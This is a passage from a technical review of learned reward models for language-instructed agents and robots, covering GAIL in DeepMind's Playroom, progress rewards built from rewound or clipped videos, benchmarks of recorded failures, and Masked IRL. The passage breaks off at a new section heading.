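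The prompts ensured that the data covered many skills, but the players chose the wording. In one game, the setter was looking at a red toy plane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver instead lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to the table, which satisfied the instruction. A reward programmed to check for the plane would have produced a false negative.

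The dataset contains 610,608 games with 320,144 different setter messages. Games lasted 55 seconds on average, and the team set aside a tenth of them for validation.

### Three sources of training signal

The policy receives a small color image of the solver's view and the text of the conversation, and it chooses 15 actions per second. Cloning trains it to reproduce what the people did.

The second signal comes from the agent's own attempts to follow instructions in the Playroom. A discriminator receives the instruction and about one second of the agent's view, and learns from human episodes as positive examples and the agent's attempts as negatives. The policy's reward is −log(1 − D), the form that Bahdanau and colleagues had recommended in their correction. Unlike the original GAIL discriminator, this one does not receive the actions. Cloning already teaches the policy which action to take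 in a given situation, so the discriminator only has to check whether the agent reaches the situations that people reach.

A copy of the agent plays the setter during practice. Early in training, the copy's instructions are often impossible to carry out, so the best version of the system replays a human setter from the dataset in half of the practice episodes.

The third signal consists of auxiliary losses, which train the network to connect words with images. In *language matching*, a classifier M receives a view v and an instruction c and decides whether they come from the same episode. For the nth episode in a batch, the loss is

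−log M(vₙ, cₙ) − log(1 − M(vₙ, cₙ₊₁)),

where cₙ₊₁ is the next episode's instruction. If the solver is holding a red robot, "lift a red robot" should match and "put three balls in a row" should not. The negative examples therefore come from successful demonstrations with the wrong instruction. A second auxiliary loss asks whether a particular object, such as a yellow duck, is in view, and the simulator supplies the answer.

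Language matching also trains the discriminator, which could otherwise tell people from the agent by memorizing an incidental patch of color in a demonstration. Abramson and colleagues weighted the language-matching loss 100 times as heavily as the adversarial loss and randomly cropped, rotated and shifted the discriminator's images. Discriminators still sometimes overfitted and rejected human episodes they had not trained on. The team noticed that these rejections were an early sign of a poor agent, which agrees with Xu and Denil's finding about memorized demonstrations.

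The paper includes one check that the reward depends on the instruction. An agent told to put a white robot on the bed received reward when it found the robot and when it put the robot down. When the researchers changed the color in the instruction and rescored the same episode, the agent received little reward.

### What each part added

The team first compared the combinations on a simple task, putting a named object on the bed. The data were 40,498 successful human episodes with program-generated instructions. The team used a programmed reward to measure the results but not for training.

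| Training | Without auxiliary losses | With auxiliary losses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Put objects on the bed, but apparently at random | As good as cloning plus GAIL without these losses, or better |
| GAIL | Not tested | Did not improve on its random starting point |
| Cloning and GAIL | Reasonable success | Best result |

For the full language games, people watched recordings of the agents and judged whether they had succeeded. Scripted tests also measured particular skills. All figures are success rates in percent:

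| Training | Human judgment | Go to an object | Lift an object | Put one object near another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 20.1 | 35 | 13 | 14 |
| Cloning and auxiliary losses | 37.3 | 47 | 55 | 19 |
| The same, with GAIL | 46.8 | 64 | 76 | 32 |
| The same, with GAIL and replayed setters | 57.0 | 69 | 79 | 37 |
| Human players | over 90 | 84 | 93 | 65 |

The auxiliary losses added 17 points to the human-judged score, while GAIL, which mainly improved movement, added 9.5. On counting questions, all four agents scored between 27 and 34 percent.

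The 9.5 points also reflect two changes, because the agent with GAIL had both a learned reward and practice in the Playroom. An agent that practiced with a different reward would have shown how much the discriminator itself contributed. The comparison on the full games leaves out GAIL without cloning, so the only evidence about GAIL alone comes from the bed task.

Two other results favor keeping the reward. Agents trained with GAIL were worse than agents trained only by cloning at predicting what people did next in held-out games, but better at completing tasks. Low error in predicting a demonstrator's actions is therefore a poor guide to success once an agent's own mistakes affect what happens next. The team also trained agents on different amounts of data, from one-sixteenth of the dataset to all of it. On instruction-following tests, the agent with GAIL improved faster as the data grew,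 so more demonstrations did not make the reward redundant within that range.

### Why GAIL worked better on an agent that could already act

Abramson and colleagues concluded that GAIL was better at reshaping an existing behavior than at building one from scratch. An untrained agent almost never completes a task in the Playroom. They calculate that if an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a human judge must watch about 1,000 attempts to find one success to reward. The same difficulty applies to a discriminator.

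The form of the reward probably made this worse. A discriminator can easily recognize an untrained agent, and −log(1 − D) hardly changes while D is close to 0, so early improvements barely increase the reward.

The agent also had little incentive to plan ahead. Its discount factor was 0.9 per action, so at 15 actions per second, a reward counted for 21 percent of its value if it was one second away and 4 percent if it was two. Human solvers took 28 seconds on average to complete an instruction. A cloned agent already walks up to objects and picks them up, so training with a horizon of a second or two can still teach it to pick up the right one.

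AGILE learned from scratch with an adversarial reward, but its episodes had 30 steps on a 5×5 grid. A typical Playroom task takes about 420 actions, at 15 per second. GAIL alone might have done better with a longer horizon, so its failure on the bed task does not establish a general limit.

### The reward disappears in 2021 and returns in 2022

The team's follow-up, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), dropped the adversarial reward and trained its agent, MIA, with only cloning and language matching. The paper does not explain why it omits GAIL. It lists a simpler training procedure among its changes and leaves reward-based learning for future work.

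MIA trained on 275,676 five-minute episodes in a larger environment with several rooms. In live sessions, people judged it successful more than 70 percent of the time, about three-quarters of the human rate. The best 2020 agent had scored 59 percent in live sessions, but in a different environment and with shorter games.

Training MIA on the 2020 data gives a better comparison. MIA beat the earlier cloned agent with auxiliary losses by "20%" on average across the scripted tests. That earlier agent had averaged 44.5 percent on the six tests, compared with 52 percent for the version with GAIL and 57 percent for the version with replayed setters. MIA therefore averaged about 53 percent if the 20 percent is relative, or about 64 percent if it means percentage points. Either way, a better network improved cloning at least as much as GAIL had. The new network processed the image in finer detail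 and chose eight consecutive sets of movements at a time.

In 2020, the team had also tried a different kind of learned evaluation model, a classifier trained on people's ratings of human games. It predicted the average success rates of different agents well but was unreliable on single episodes. Its balanced accuracy, which weights successes and failures equally, was 82 percent on human games but only 62 percent on the best agent's games, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People had succeeded in 93 percent of the training games, so the classifier had few examples of failure, and none of them came from agents.

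For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the team collected such examples on a large scale. People watched recorded episodes, most of them involving agents, and marked 5.1 million moments of progress or error. A network learned to assign a higher score U after a mark of progress and a lower one after an error, and the reward for each step was the change in U. The team also created extra negative examples by swapping instructions between episodes.

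The new agent started from a cloned policy and continued cloning while it practiced on this reward. It succeeded in 89 percent of live interactions, which is 93 percent of the human rate. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, cloning had stopped improving, and adding the reward roughly doubled the success rate. This supports the 2020 conclusion that a reward is most useful after imitation, here with a reward based on failures that people had labelled. The drawback is the labeling work. The labels only cover behavior near that of the agents people watched, so a much better agent would need new labels.

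### How cloning became the standard for robots

Robotics researchers also chose cloning. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, preferred it to inverse reinforcement learning for its stability and ease of use. People steered a simulated robot to play with objects on a table, and others wrote instructions to fit short clips of the play, a form of manual goal relabeling. Less than 1 percent of the data needed these instructions. For the rest, the policy used the final image of each clip as its goal. A pretrained language model helped the policy follow instructions containing synonyms that were missing from the training instructions.

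BC-Z (2021) and RT-1 (2022) applied cloning to physical robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that RT-1 trained on about 130,000 episodes from 13 robots. Its successor, RT-2, started from a network pretrained on web images and text, and represented robot actions as text. Researchers call such networks vision-language-action models, or VLAs. The open model OpenVLA trained on 970,000 episodes from a collection shared by many laboratories.

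Cloning suited this approach because it needs no practice runs and its target is a fixed set of recorded actions. In adversarial training, by contrast, each update to the policy or the discriminator changes what the other has to learn. Cloning is also ordinary supervised learning, so it can continue training a pretrained model in much the same way as before.

Cloning still needed demonstrations, which are expensive to record on robots. Bai, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* that robot learning still lacks the reliable gains from scale found in language and vision. Cloning also gives a robot no measure of whether it has fulfilled an instruction and no way to improve through practice. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

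In 2026, cloning is still the default way to adapt a VLA to a new robot or task, according to Kadam and Parsa. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition in simulated housework, builds on the 2025 VLA π0.5 but uses an agent based on GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks.

Reinforcement learning has become a practical second stage after imitation. *RL Token* (2026) presents it as a way to perform better than demonstrations alone allow. RECAP, a method Kadam and Parsa describe, learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections, and estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. On its hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate.

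## 2025–2026: Progress rewards and manufactured failures

The robot reward models of 2025 and 2026 learn from fixed collections of video, without an adversary. Developers freeze the model before a robot begins practicing with its rewards, so the robot's own successes never enter the training data as failures, which was the weakness of AGILE's replay buffer. But a frozen model, unlike AGILE's discriminator, cannot be corrected during practice. If it rewards the wrong behavior, it will continue to do so.

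Most of these models output a progress reward. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that this is because a signal at the end of a run shows whether the robot has finished, but not whether its current behavior is helping, changing nothing or undoing earlier work. In *RoboReward*'s tests on three simulated tasks, policies did nearly as well with a learned progress score as with the simulator's true success signal, and much worse with a learned yes-or-no judgment of success.

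Developers can label progress in a successful demonstration by each frame's position, because the middle frame is roughly halfway through the task. They can't label failed attempts this way, and robot datasets contain few of them. Developers therefore manufacture failures, usually from successful demonstrations.

### Ranking frames, and failures made with random actions

Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, trained a model that gives a score S(v, c) to a video v and an instruction c. For each video, the model has to pick out the right instruction from the N in a training batch. The loss is

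−log [exp S(v, c) / Σⱼ exp S(v, cⱼ)],

and a second term does the same for one instruction and N videos. A constant score gives every instruction a probability of 1/N, so a model has to tell the instructions apart to do better.

This contrast still allows a shortcut. If only one video in the batch contains a cyan cylinder, the model can match it to "grasp the cyan object" without checking whether the robot grasped anything. To discourage this, Alakuijala and colleagues added a ranking loss and a set of failures. The ranking loss,

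Σₜ max(0, S(vₜ, c) − S(vₜ₊₁, c)),

where vₜ is the video up to frame t, penalizes every drop in the score during a successful run. The failures come from Meta-World, a simulated set of 50 robot-arm tasks. The researchers recorded 2,000 successful runs and produced 1,600 failures by replacing the demonstrator's actions with random ones 70 percent of the time. The failures have no instruction of their own and serve only as wrong answers when the model matches an instruction to a video.

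The researchers checked the design on 19 scenes from another simulator. In each scene, one video showed the robot grasping the right object and the others showed it grasping wrong ones. The ranking loss raised accuracy from 80 to 88 percent, a gain of between one and two scenes. Every version they compared had trained with failures, so the comparison does not measure how much the failures helped.

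They then trained policies on 25 Meta-World tasks, using the simulator's true success reward with or without the critic's score. They measured success after as much practice as a policy needs to solve each task with a hand-designed reward. Average success was 58 percent without the critic and 78 percent with it. With a critic trained on 698,000 real-robot videos, almost none of which showed the arm used in the simulator, it was 63 percent. This is a demanding test of transfer, but a 5-point gain is weak evidence when each average is uncertain by about 4 points.

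### ReWiND: running a success backward

*ReWiND* manufactures failures from its demonstrations instead of collecting them, arguing that collection would add to the demonstrators' work and that existing datasets lack failures.

The reward model R receives the video so far and an instruction. For a successful video of T frames, training minimizes

Σₜ (R(o₁…oₜ, c) − t/T)²,

so the target rises steadily to 1. For a video of some other task, the target is 0 at every frame, which makes the reward depend on the instruction.

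Neither case teaches the score to fall. ReWiND therefore picks a random frame i, plays some of the preceding frames backward from there, and drops the rest of the video. Suppose a ten-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup, and its gripper closes on the cup at frame 6. Cutting the video there and rewinding it by three frames gives a nine-frame clip with these labels:

| Position in the clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
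|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Label | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The clip resembles a robot that takes hold of the cup, loses it and backs away.

Frame 5 has the label 0.5 both times it appears, so a model that judges each image correctly fits the whole clip. A model that only counts frames would output 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at the last three positions, with a squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.56. A model could easily learn to count, because ReWiND reduces every video to 16 frames, so the eighth is always about halfway through. To discourage this, ReWiND gives the network a position marker only for the first frame.

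ReWiND rewinds 80 percent of its training videos and pairs 20 percent with the wrong instruction. One in ten rewound videos goes back only three frames, to imitate a near miss. ReWiND trains on about five demonstrations of each task from the robot's workplace, plus about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings shared by many laboratories. A language model writes extra wordings for the workplace tasks. Because it has so few workplace demonstrations, ReWiND keeps its pretrained image and language encoders frozen and trains only a small network on top of them.

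Using t/T as the label assumes that every moment contributes equally. If a demonstrator pauses for a third of the video, the target still rises by a third during the pause.

### How well the scores rank failed attempts

ReWiND trained its reward model on 20 Meta-World tasks with five demonstrations each, then tested it on 17 other tasks. The new tasks had familiar scenes but needed new motions, such as closing a door instead of opening it.

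One test measured whether the score rises over time in successful videos. Another used attempts by partly trained policies, with two failures, two near successes and two successes per task, and measured whether the average scores came out in the right order. Both tests use a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Reward model | Rise over successful videos | Order of attempts |
|---|---|---|
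| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Without extra wordings | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Without Open-X | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Without Meta-World demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| With a position marker on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.47 |

LIV is an earlier reward model that scores single images. The comparison with Video-Language Critic applies only to small datasets, because the critic had 100 successful demonstrations and no failures in this test, far less data than its designers used.

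Rewinding made its largest difference on the order of attempts, which it is meant to improve. The version with a marker on every frame did best on successful videos but worse on real attempts. ReWiND attributes this to the model learning that rewards go up regardless of the input. This shows a weakness in the test on successful videos, since a reward that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score for rising over time.

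ReWiND's reward transfers much better to new tasks in a familiar environment than to a new environment. When the model was trained on Open-X alone, without Meta-World demonstrations, it still gave rising scores to successful videos but could barely tell failures from successes.

### From the reward to a working policy

ReWiND trains a policy offline on the demonstrations, labelled with the learned reward, and then lets it practice a new task. In Meta-World, the policy succeeded 79 percent of the time on eight new tasks after 100,000 steps, about twice the rate with Video-Language Critic's reward. Policies that practiced with only a success signal ended with success rates near zero. The 79 percent figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

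The team also used a pair of low-cost robot arms on a table. An hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12 to 68 percent, while practice with Video-Language Critic's reward raised it from 8 to 10 percent. The team counts three of the five tasks as unseen, but two of them, "open the red trash bin" and "put the orange cup on the red plate", are on its list of demonstrated tasks. The new elements in those two were clutter around the bin and a more distant plate. Only the third, "put the fruit-colored object in the box", used new wording.

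In both settings, the robot needs to be told when it has succeeded. On the real arms, a person watched, ended the run and triggered a bonus reward. A threshold on the score could not replace the person, because the range of scores varies between new tasks. This variation resembles the unknown constant that each instruction adds to a reward in AIRL.

Like −log(1 − D), a progress reward can encourage a robot to hover just short of the goal, and the bonus for finishing also counters this. In Meta-World, a run lasts at most 128 steps and the reward per step is at most about 1, so a bonus of 200 always makes finishing worthwhile. On the real arms, the bonus was 125 and a run could last 250 steps. Hovering at a reward of 0.9 per step would give 225 in total, or about 83 with a discount factor of 0.99, so finishing is better there only because of discounting.

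Practice did not correct a policy that began by confidently doing the wrong task. The reward was also low for a successful demonstration of scrubbing a plate. The team suspects this happened because its Open-X data contained no two-armed robots and the camera's view of the sponge was partly blocked.

### Changing the instruction or ending the video early

*RoboReward* grades only the end of an episode, on a scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (everything the instruction asks for). Its successful videos come from Open-X and start with a grade of 5. It then creates lower-graded examples in two ways.

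*Counterfactual relabeling* is the reverse of goal relabeling. It turns a success into a failure by keeping the video and changing the instruction. One model describes the video in detail, and a language model then proposes commands that the video fulfills only partly or not at all. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" earns none. A final check discards pairs whose grade does not fit the written rules.

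*Negative clipping* keeps the instruction and ends the video early, at fixed fractions of its length. The same automatic check applies.

The training set also includes the scored runs from RoboArena. The team compared three versions of its smaller model by average error in grade points:

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
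| Without any manufactured negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The manufactured negatives made no difference on RoboArena runs, probably because the model already had real failures from that source.

The team concludes that RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot, covers too little on its own. This is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. In the bottom row, every training video from outside RoboArena had a grade of 5, so the model could learn to give a 5 to any video of another robot. The benchmark's failures outside RoboArena also came from the same process as the training negatives, although people checked each test label. A model trained on RoboArena alone would have shown how much of the error came from narrow coverage.

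The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665. The team then used it to train a real robot arm on two new tasks, with 20 test runs for each result:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google DeepMind's general model for robotics, had a higher error on the benchmark. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

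### What each kind of failure can teach

Each kind of failure has its own blind spot:

| Negative example | What it teaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Video paired with another task's instruction | The reward has to depend on the instruction | Mistakes among objects in the same scene |
| Rewound video | The score should fall when work comes undone | Any situation that never arises in a successful run |
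| Clipped video | An unfinished job is not a success | Attempts that run to the end and go wrong |
| Counterfactual instruction | Which object, place or action the words refer to | Careless execution of the right task |
| Simulated run with random actions | The right objects in view do not mean success | Near misses by a competent policy |
| Recorded failure of a real robot | What that failure looks like | Rare failures and other robots |

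The methods in the first four rows use only images from successful runs, which limits the failures they can show. If no demonstrator spilled anything, rewinding, clipping or relabeling the demonstrations cannot produce an image of nuts scattered around a plate. Rewinding can also produce events that never happen, such as nuts flying back into a cup. ReWiND argues that such clips do no harm because the robot will never encounter these events.

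Some manufactured negatives are false negatives, because a randomly chosen video may show the same task or a language model may propose a command that the video fulfills. RoboReward includes a final check to catch such errors, but random pairing does not.

Counterfactual instructions may also let a reward model take the same shortcut as LangGoalIRL's discriminator, which learned to recognize generated wording. In RoboReward's Open-X data, commands invented by a language model never have a grade of 5, so a reward model could lower its error by detecting their style without checking the video. RoboReward also uses a language model to correct the spelling and grammar of the original instructions, which may hide the difference in style. Having the reward model grade the same instructions without the videos would test whether it can use this shortcut.

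### Against human rankings of real robot runs

Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human judgments from RoboArena, where people score robot runs from 0 to 100. The models were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine (a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress) and GVL, which asks a general model (here GPT-5) to score the frames. For each pair of runs on the same task with different human scores, they checked whether the reward model ranked the two runs in the same order as the human scores, which guessing would do half the time.

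The three models agreed with people on 72 to 77 percent of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52 and 62 percent for using tools. When the models were wrong, they tended to score too high. ReWiND's and GVL's scores kept rising when a robot spilled nuts outside the plate, and all three models gave high scores to the robot that knocked the bowl with the lid it had been told to lower carefully.

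The audit probably makes ReWiND look worse than it is, because Tian and colleagues trained it on Open-X alone, without the few demonstrations from the robot's workplace that the method expects. An ablation in the ReWiND paper had already shown that this version ranks attempts badly.

The audit also ranks runs by the sum of their per-frame scores, which favors slow robots unless all the videos have the same number of frames. Suppose a perfect progress model scores a run that finishes in ten frames. Its scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 add up to 5.5. A run that reaches the halfway point in five frames and then stalls for 15 more gets 1.5 + 7.5 = 9, so it ranks higher. Neither point explains why agreement falls as tasks get harder, so the main finding probably holds.

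Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it:

- **Written descriptions**, condensed from the evaluators' comments, brought little or no improvement.
- **Descriptions with videos of real failures** raised agreement by about 8 percent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are easy to see.
- **Descriptions, videos and a score for every frame** raised it by about 10 percent even on pouring and tool use.

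Nobody had labelled the frames by hand, so the researchers used GVL to score each pair of runs ten times. They kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference and used the worse run's scores as the example.

These results show that real failures from a task help a model judge other attempts at it. They do not show whether real failures work better than manufactured ones, because no prompt contained rewound or clipped videos. A prompt with videos of successes would have been another useful control, since any video of the task might help.

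### What recorded failures add in training

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train a model on more than a million trajectories, including many failed robot runs with no progress labels. They show the model a successful and a failed run of the same instruction and train it to pick the better one, which avoids having to guess the missing labels. They make more pairs from rewound videos and videos of other tasks, so the model learns from recorded and manufactured failures in the same way.

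They built the model up in stages. The table shows how well its final scores ranked attempts at the same task, using a rank correlation. The simulated tasks were new to the model, and the real runs came from new scenes at three institutions:

| Training | Simulated tasks | Real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, no failed runs | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.92 | 0.64 |

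Failed runs helped in both settings. In simulation, adding 1,929 of them to 1,709 successes made the largest difference. On real runs, the comparisons alone contributed 0.23, and adding failed runs contributed another 0.10. How a model uses manufactured failures can therefore matter as much as whether it has recorded ones. The correlation between score and time in successful real videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so this common test would not have shown the improvement.

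Liang and colleagues also had a real robot practice while the reward model decided when each run was complete and people only put the objects back. Success at one task rose from 20 to 85 percent with Robometer, and to 55 percent with RoboReward's smaller model. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the run early and reinforced the mistake. Counterfactual instructions are supposed to prevent this error, but here they were not enough. The two models also differ in the amount of data and the form of the score, so the 30-point gap does not measure the value of failed runs.

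### The case for manufactured failures

The best argument for manufactured failures is that they are easy to produce. Real failures are slow and risky to collect, and each one shows a single robot in a single place. Rewinding takes almost no effort and works on any recording, so it can turn 356,000 successes from many laboratories into as many failures as training needs. No team could stage real failures across that many robots and rooms. ReWiND's robot arms improved from 12 to 68 percent with a reward model that had never trained on a recorded failure, which shows that manufactured failures can be good enough for practice.

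Tian and colleagues accept part of this argument. They want synthetic failures to complement real ones, and suggest using recorded failures to improve simulators that then generate many more. They also point out that robots already fail during ordinary testing. Keeping those recordings takes far less work than staging new failures. The remaining work is labelling, and Robometer's comparisons avoid most of it because they require only knowing that a run failed.

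Manufactured failures are therefore most useful for teaching a model to follow the instruction across many scenes. Recorded failures are needed to show damage, spills and clumsy handling, which editing a successful video cannot reproduce. Recent datasets have begun to keep recorded failures. *Event2Reward* (2026), for example, labels about 73,000 trajectories and has separate categories for failures and for successes reached by a poor route.

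### A benchmark for mistakes and recovery

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (October 2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues introduced ReSTEP, a dataset that marks the frames in which a robot makes a mistake. They object that reversed video can show physically impossible motion and does not capture how real mistakes and recoveries unfold.

ReSTEP has 3,156 episodes of a robot turning parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Only 263 contain a mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Of these, 179 come from the 244 episodes in which a learned policy controlled the robot and a person stepped in when necessary. The other 84 come from the 2,912 episodes in which a person controlled the robot throughout. Expert demonstrations are evidently a poor source of failures, even when nobody filters the failures out.

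The images of mistakes are real, but the progress labels still come from a formula. During a mistake, the target falls as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero. A rewound clip follows almost the same rule. The label therefore depends on how long the mistake lasted instead of how much work it undid. If progress had been rising by 0.01 per frame, a bottle that takes five frames to fall on the floor lowers the target by 0.05, while 40 frames of harmless fumbling lower it by 0.40.

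Wang and colleagues tested their progress model, REMORA, against SARM, an earlier model that uses labelled stages. REMORA's average error was lower on parcels (0.011 against 0.018), but only one of the 196 test episodes contained a mistake. On bottles, where 25 of the 120 episodes contained a mistake, the models' average errors were almost equal (0.033 and 0.035), and SARM was better at ordering the moments within an episode.

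Both models had trained on the same targets, including those for real mistakes, so the comparison cannot show whether real mistakes are more useful for training than rewound ones. Every episode in ReSTEP ends in success, so the benchmark can test whether a score falls when a robot drops a bottle, but not whether a model would assign a full score if the robot left the bottle on the floor.

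## 2025–2026: Using language and demonstrations to correct each other

A reward model trained on a few demonstrations can depend on details that the demonstrator did not care about. Examples of failure expose some of these mistakes, but the instruction is also evidence about which details matter. Masked IRL (Hwang et al., 2025) uses the instruction to limit what the reward depends on. When the instruction is vague, the method uses the demonstration to clarify it.

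### One path, several possible reasons

Suppose a user guides a robot arm by hand as it carries a cup of coffee across a desk. A laptop lies on the direct route, and a colleague stands nearby. The user moves the cup around the laptop and close to the colleague. The aim may have been to protect the laptop, to bring the cup near the colleague, or both. A reward based on any of these aims would explain the demonstration, but the rewards favor different paths when the laptop is somewhere else. Demonstrations in varied layouts would help tell them apart, but they take time to record.

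The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" would settle the question, but LC-RL's network would still have to learn from demonstrations which of its other inputs the word "laptop" refers to. People also give incomplete instructions, such as "stay away," which doesn't name the laptop, or "laptop," which doesn't specify whether the robot should approach or avoid it.

### From a vague instruction to a trained reward

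In Masked IRL, the state is a list of 19 numbers. Three give the position of the robot's gripper and nine its orientation. Another three give the person's position, three the laptop's, and one the height of the table. The method has four steps:

1. **Clarify.** If the instruction is vague, a language model (GPT-5) receives it with the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two endpoints. The model proposes one or two clearer instructions that would explain how the paths differ.
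2. **Mask.** A second language model (GPT-4o) marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant to the clear instruction (1) or irrelevant (0).
3. **Train.** The reward network learns from the demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL, with a penalty for depending on irrelevant numbers.
4. **Choose a path.** For a new instruction, the network scores the candidate paths and the robot takes the one with the highest total reward. This step needs no mask.

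The comparison in the first step comes from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024). In that method, a language model compared a demonstration with the best path under the current reward, identified a feature that the reward lacked, and wrote code to calculate it. IRL then set the feature's weight.

In the laptop example, the measurements might be:

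| | Shortest path | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the laptop | 5 cm | 30 cm |
| Closest distance to the colleague | 40 cm | 25 cm |
| Height above the table | 15 cm | 15 cm |

The demonstration alone fits both "stay away from the laptop" and "stay close to the colleague". The instruction "stay away" rules out the second, but it could refer to the laptop, the colleague or the table. The user moved the cup closer to the colleague and kept it at the same height, which leaves only the laptop, so the clarified instruction is "Stay away from the laptop".

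The mask then marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant, which leaves 13 irrelevant numbers. To train the network to ignore these, Masked IRL adds random noise to one of them at a time and measures how much the reward changes:

L_mask = E [ Σ_s Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾, c) − r(s, c)| ].

Here mⱼ is the mask for the jth number, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with noise between 0 and 1 added to that number. If shifting the colleague's position changes the reward from 0.8 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.3. Shifting the laptop adds no penalty, because its mask is 1.

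A constant reward would make this penalty zero, so training minimizes a weighted sum,

L_IRL + λ L_mask,

where L_IRL is LC-RL's loss. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

### Why a penalty tolerates wrong masks

A simpler design would set every irrelevant number to zero before the network receives it. But if the language model wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network would receive the same input whether the laptop was on the left or the right, so no amount of training could teach it to avoid the laptop.

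With the penalty, the network can still use the laptop's position. Doing so adds to L_mask, but ignoring the position makes the demonstrations less probable, which raises L_IRL. If the demonstrations give strong enough evidence, the network will use the position despite the mask. The same network serves all instructions, so it can also learn about laptops from other demonstrations whose masks are correct.

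The penalty has another advantage after training. Hwang and colleagues explain that the trained network uses the instruction and the state to determine what matters. A network trained on deleted inputs would presumably need a mask for each new instruction, and errors in that mask would directly affect the reward.

### Evidence from simulation and a real arm

The simulated task was to carry a mug to a goal on a table with a laptop and a person nearby. A preference gave each of five features a weight of +1, −1 or 0. The features were the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. There are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the one where every weight is zero. The researchers trained on 40 of them, then fine-tuned and tested on 30 others.

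The main measure was the *win rate*, how often the learned reward scores the better of two paths higher. All the methods used the same network, so the LC-RL baseline differed from Masked IRL only in lacking the mask. LC-RL needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach a comparable win rate, though the abstract gives this figure as the maximum. Deleting inputs worked well with correct masks but poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

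A separate test covered vague instructions for six preferences, each about a single object. Some left out the object ("Stay close") and others the relation ("Table"). The language model's proposals included the right meaning 76.4 percent of the time. With three possible objects and two possible relations, guessing would be right about 42 percent of the time if both kinds of instruction were equally common. The prompt's worked examples made the task easier by including "Stay away" and an object named on its own.

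Clarification also improved the masks. In the table, precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that really were, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Clarification raised precision but slightly lowered recall. A vague instruction apparently leads the model to mark too much, which weakens the penalty but leaves nothing out. A wrong clarification can leave out the object the user meant.

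With clear instructions, the model never left out a relevant number (perfect recall), so deletion would have done no harm. Deletion's poor results with language-model masks probably come from preferences that combine several features.

Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4 percent higher win rate on new preferences than LC-RL with vague ones. This result somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate set. A user could not pick that set without already knowing what each instruction meant.

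For the real robot, two experts guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues measured *regret*, the difference in true reward between the best available path and the path chosen using the learned reward. With language-model masks, their method's regret on new preferences was 44.8 percent lower than LC-RL's. With correct masks it was 59.4 percent lower, so better masks could still improve the result.

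These experiments all use one handover task, in which the robot knows every object's position. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* also describes the arm wiping a table and handing over a bag of chips, and reports plans to add cameras. A camera-based version would need a different kind of mask, because the laptop would not always appear at the same pixels.

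The tests also mostly rank existing paths, which does not show whether a policy that practices on the reward would exploit its errors.

### When the user leaves out something important

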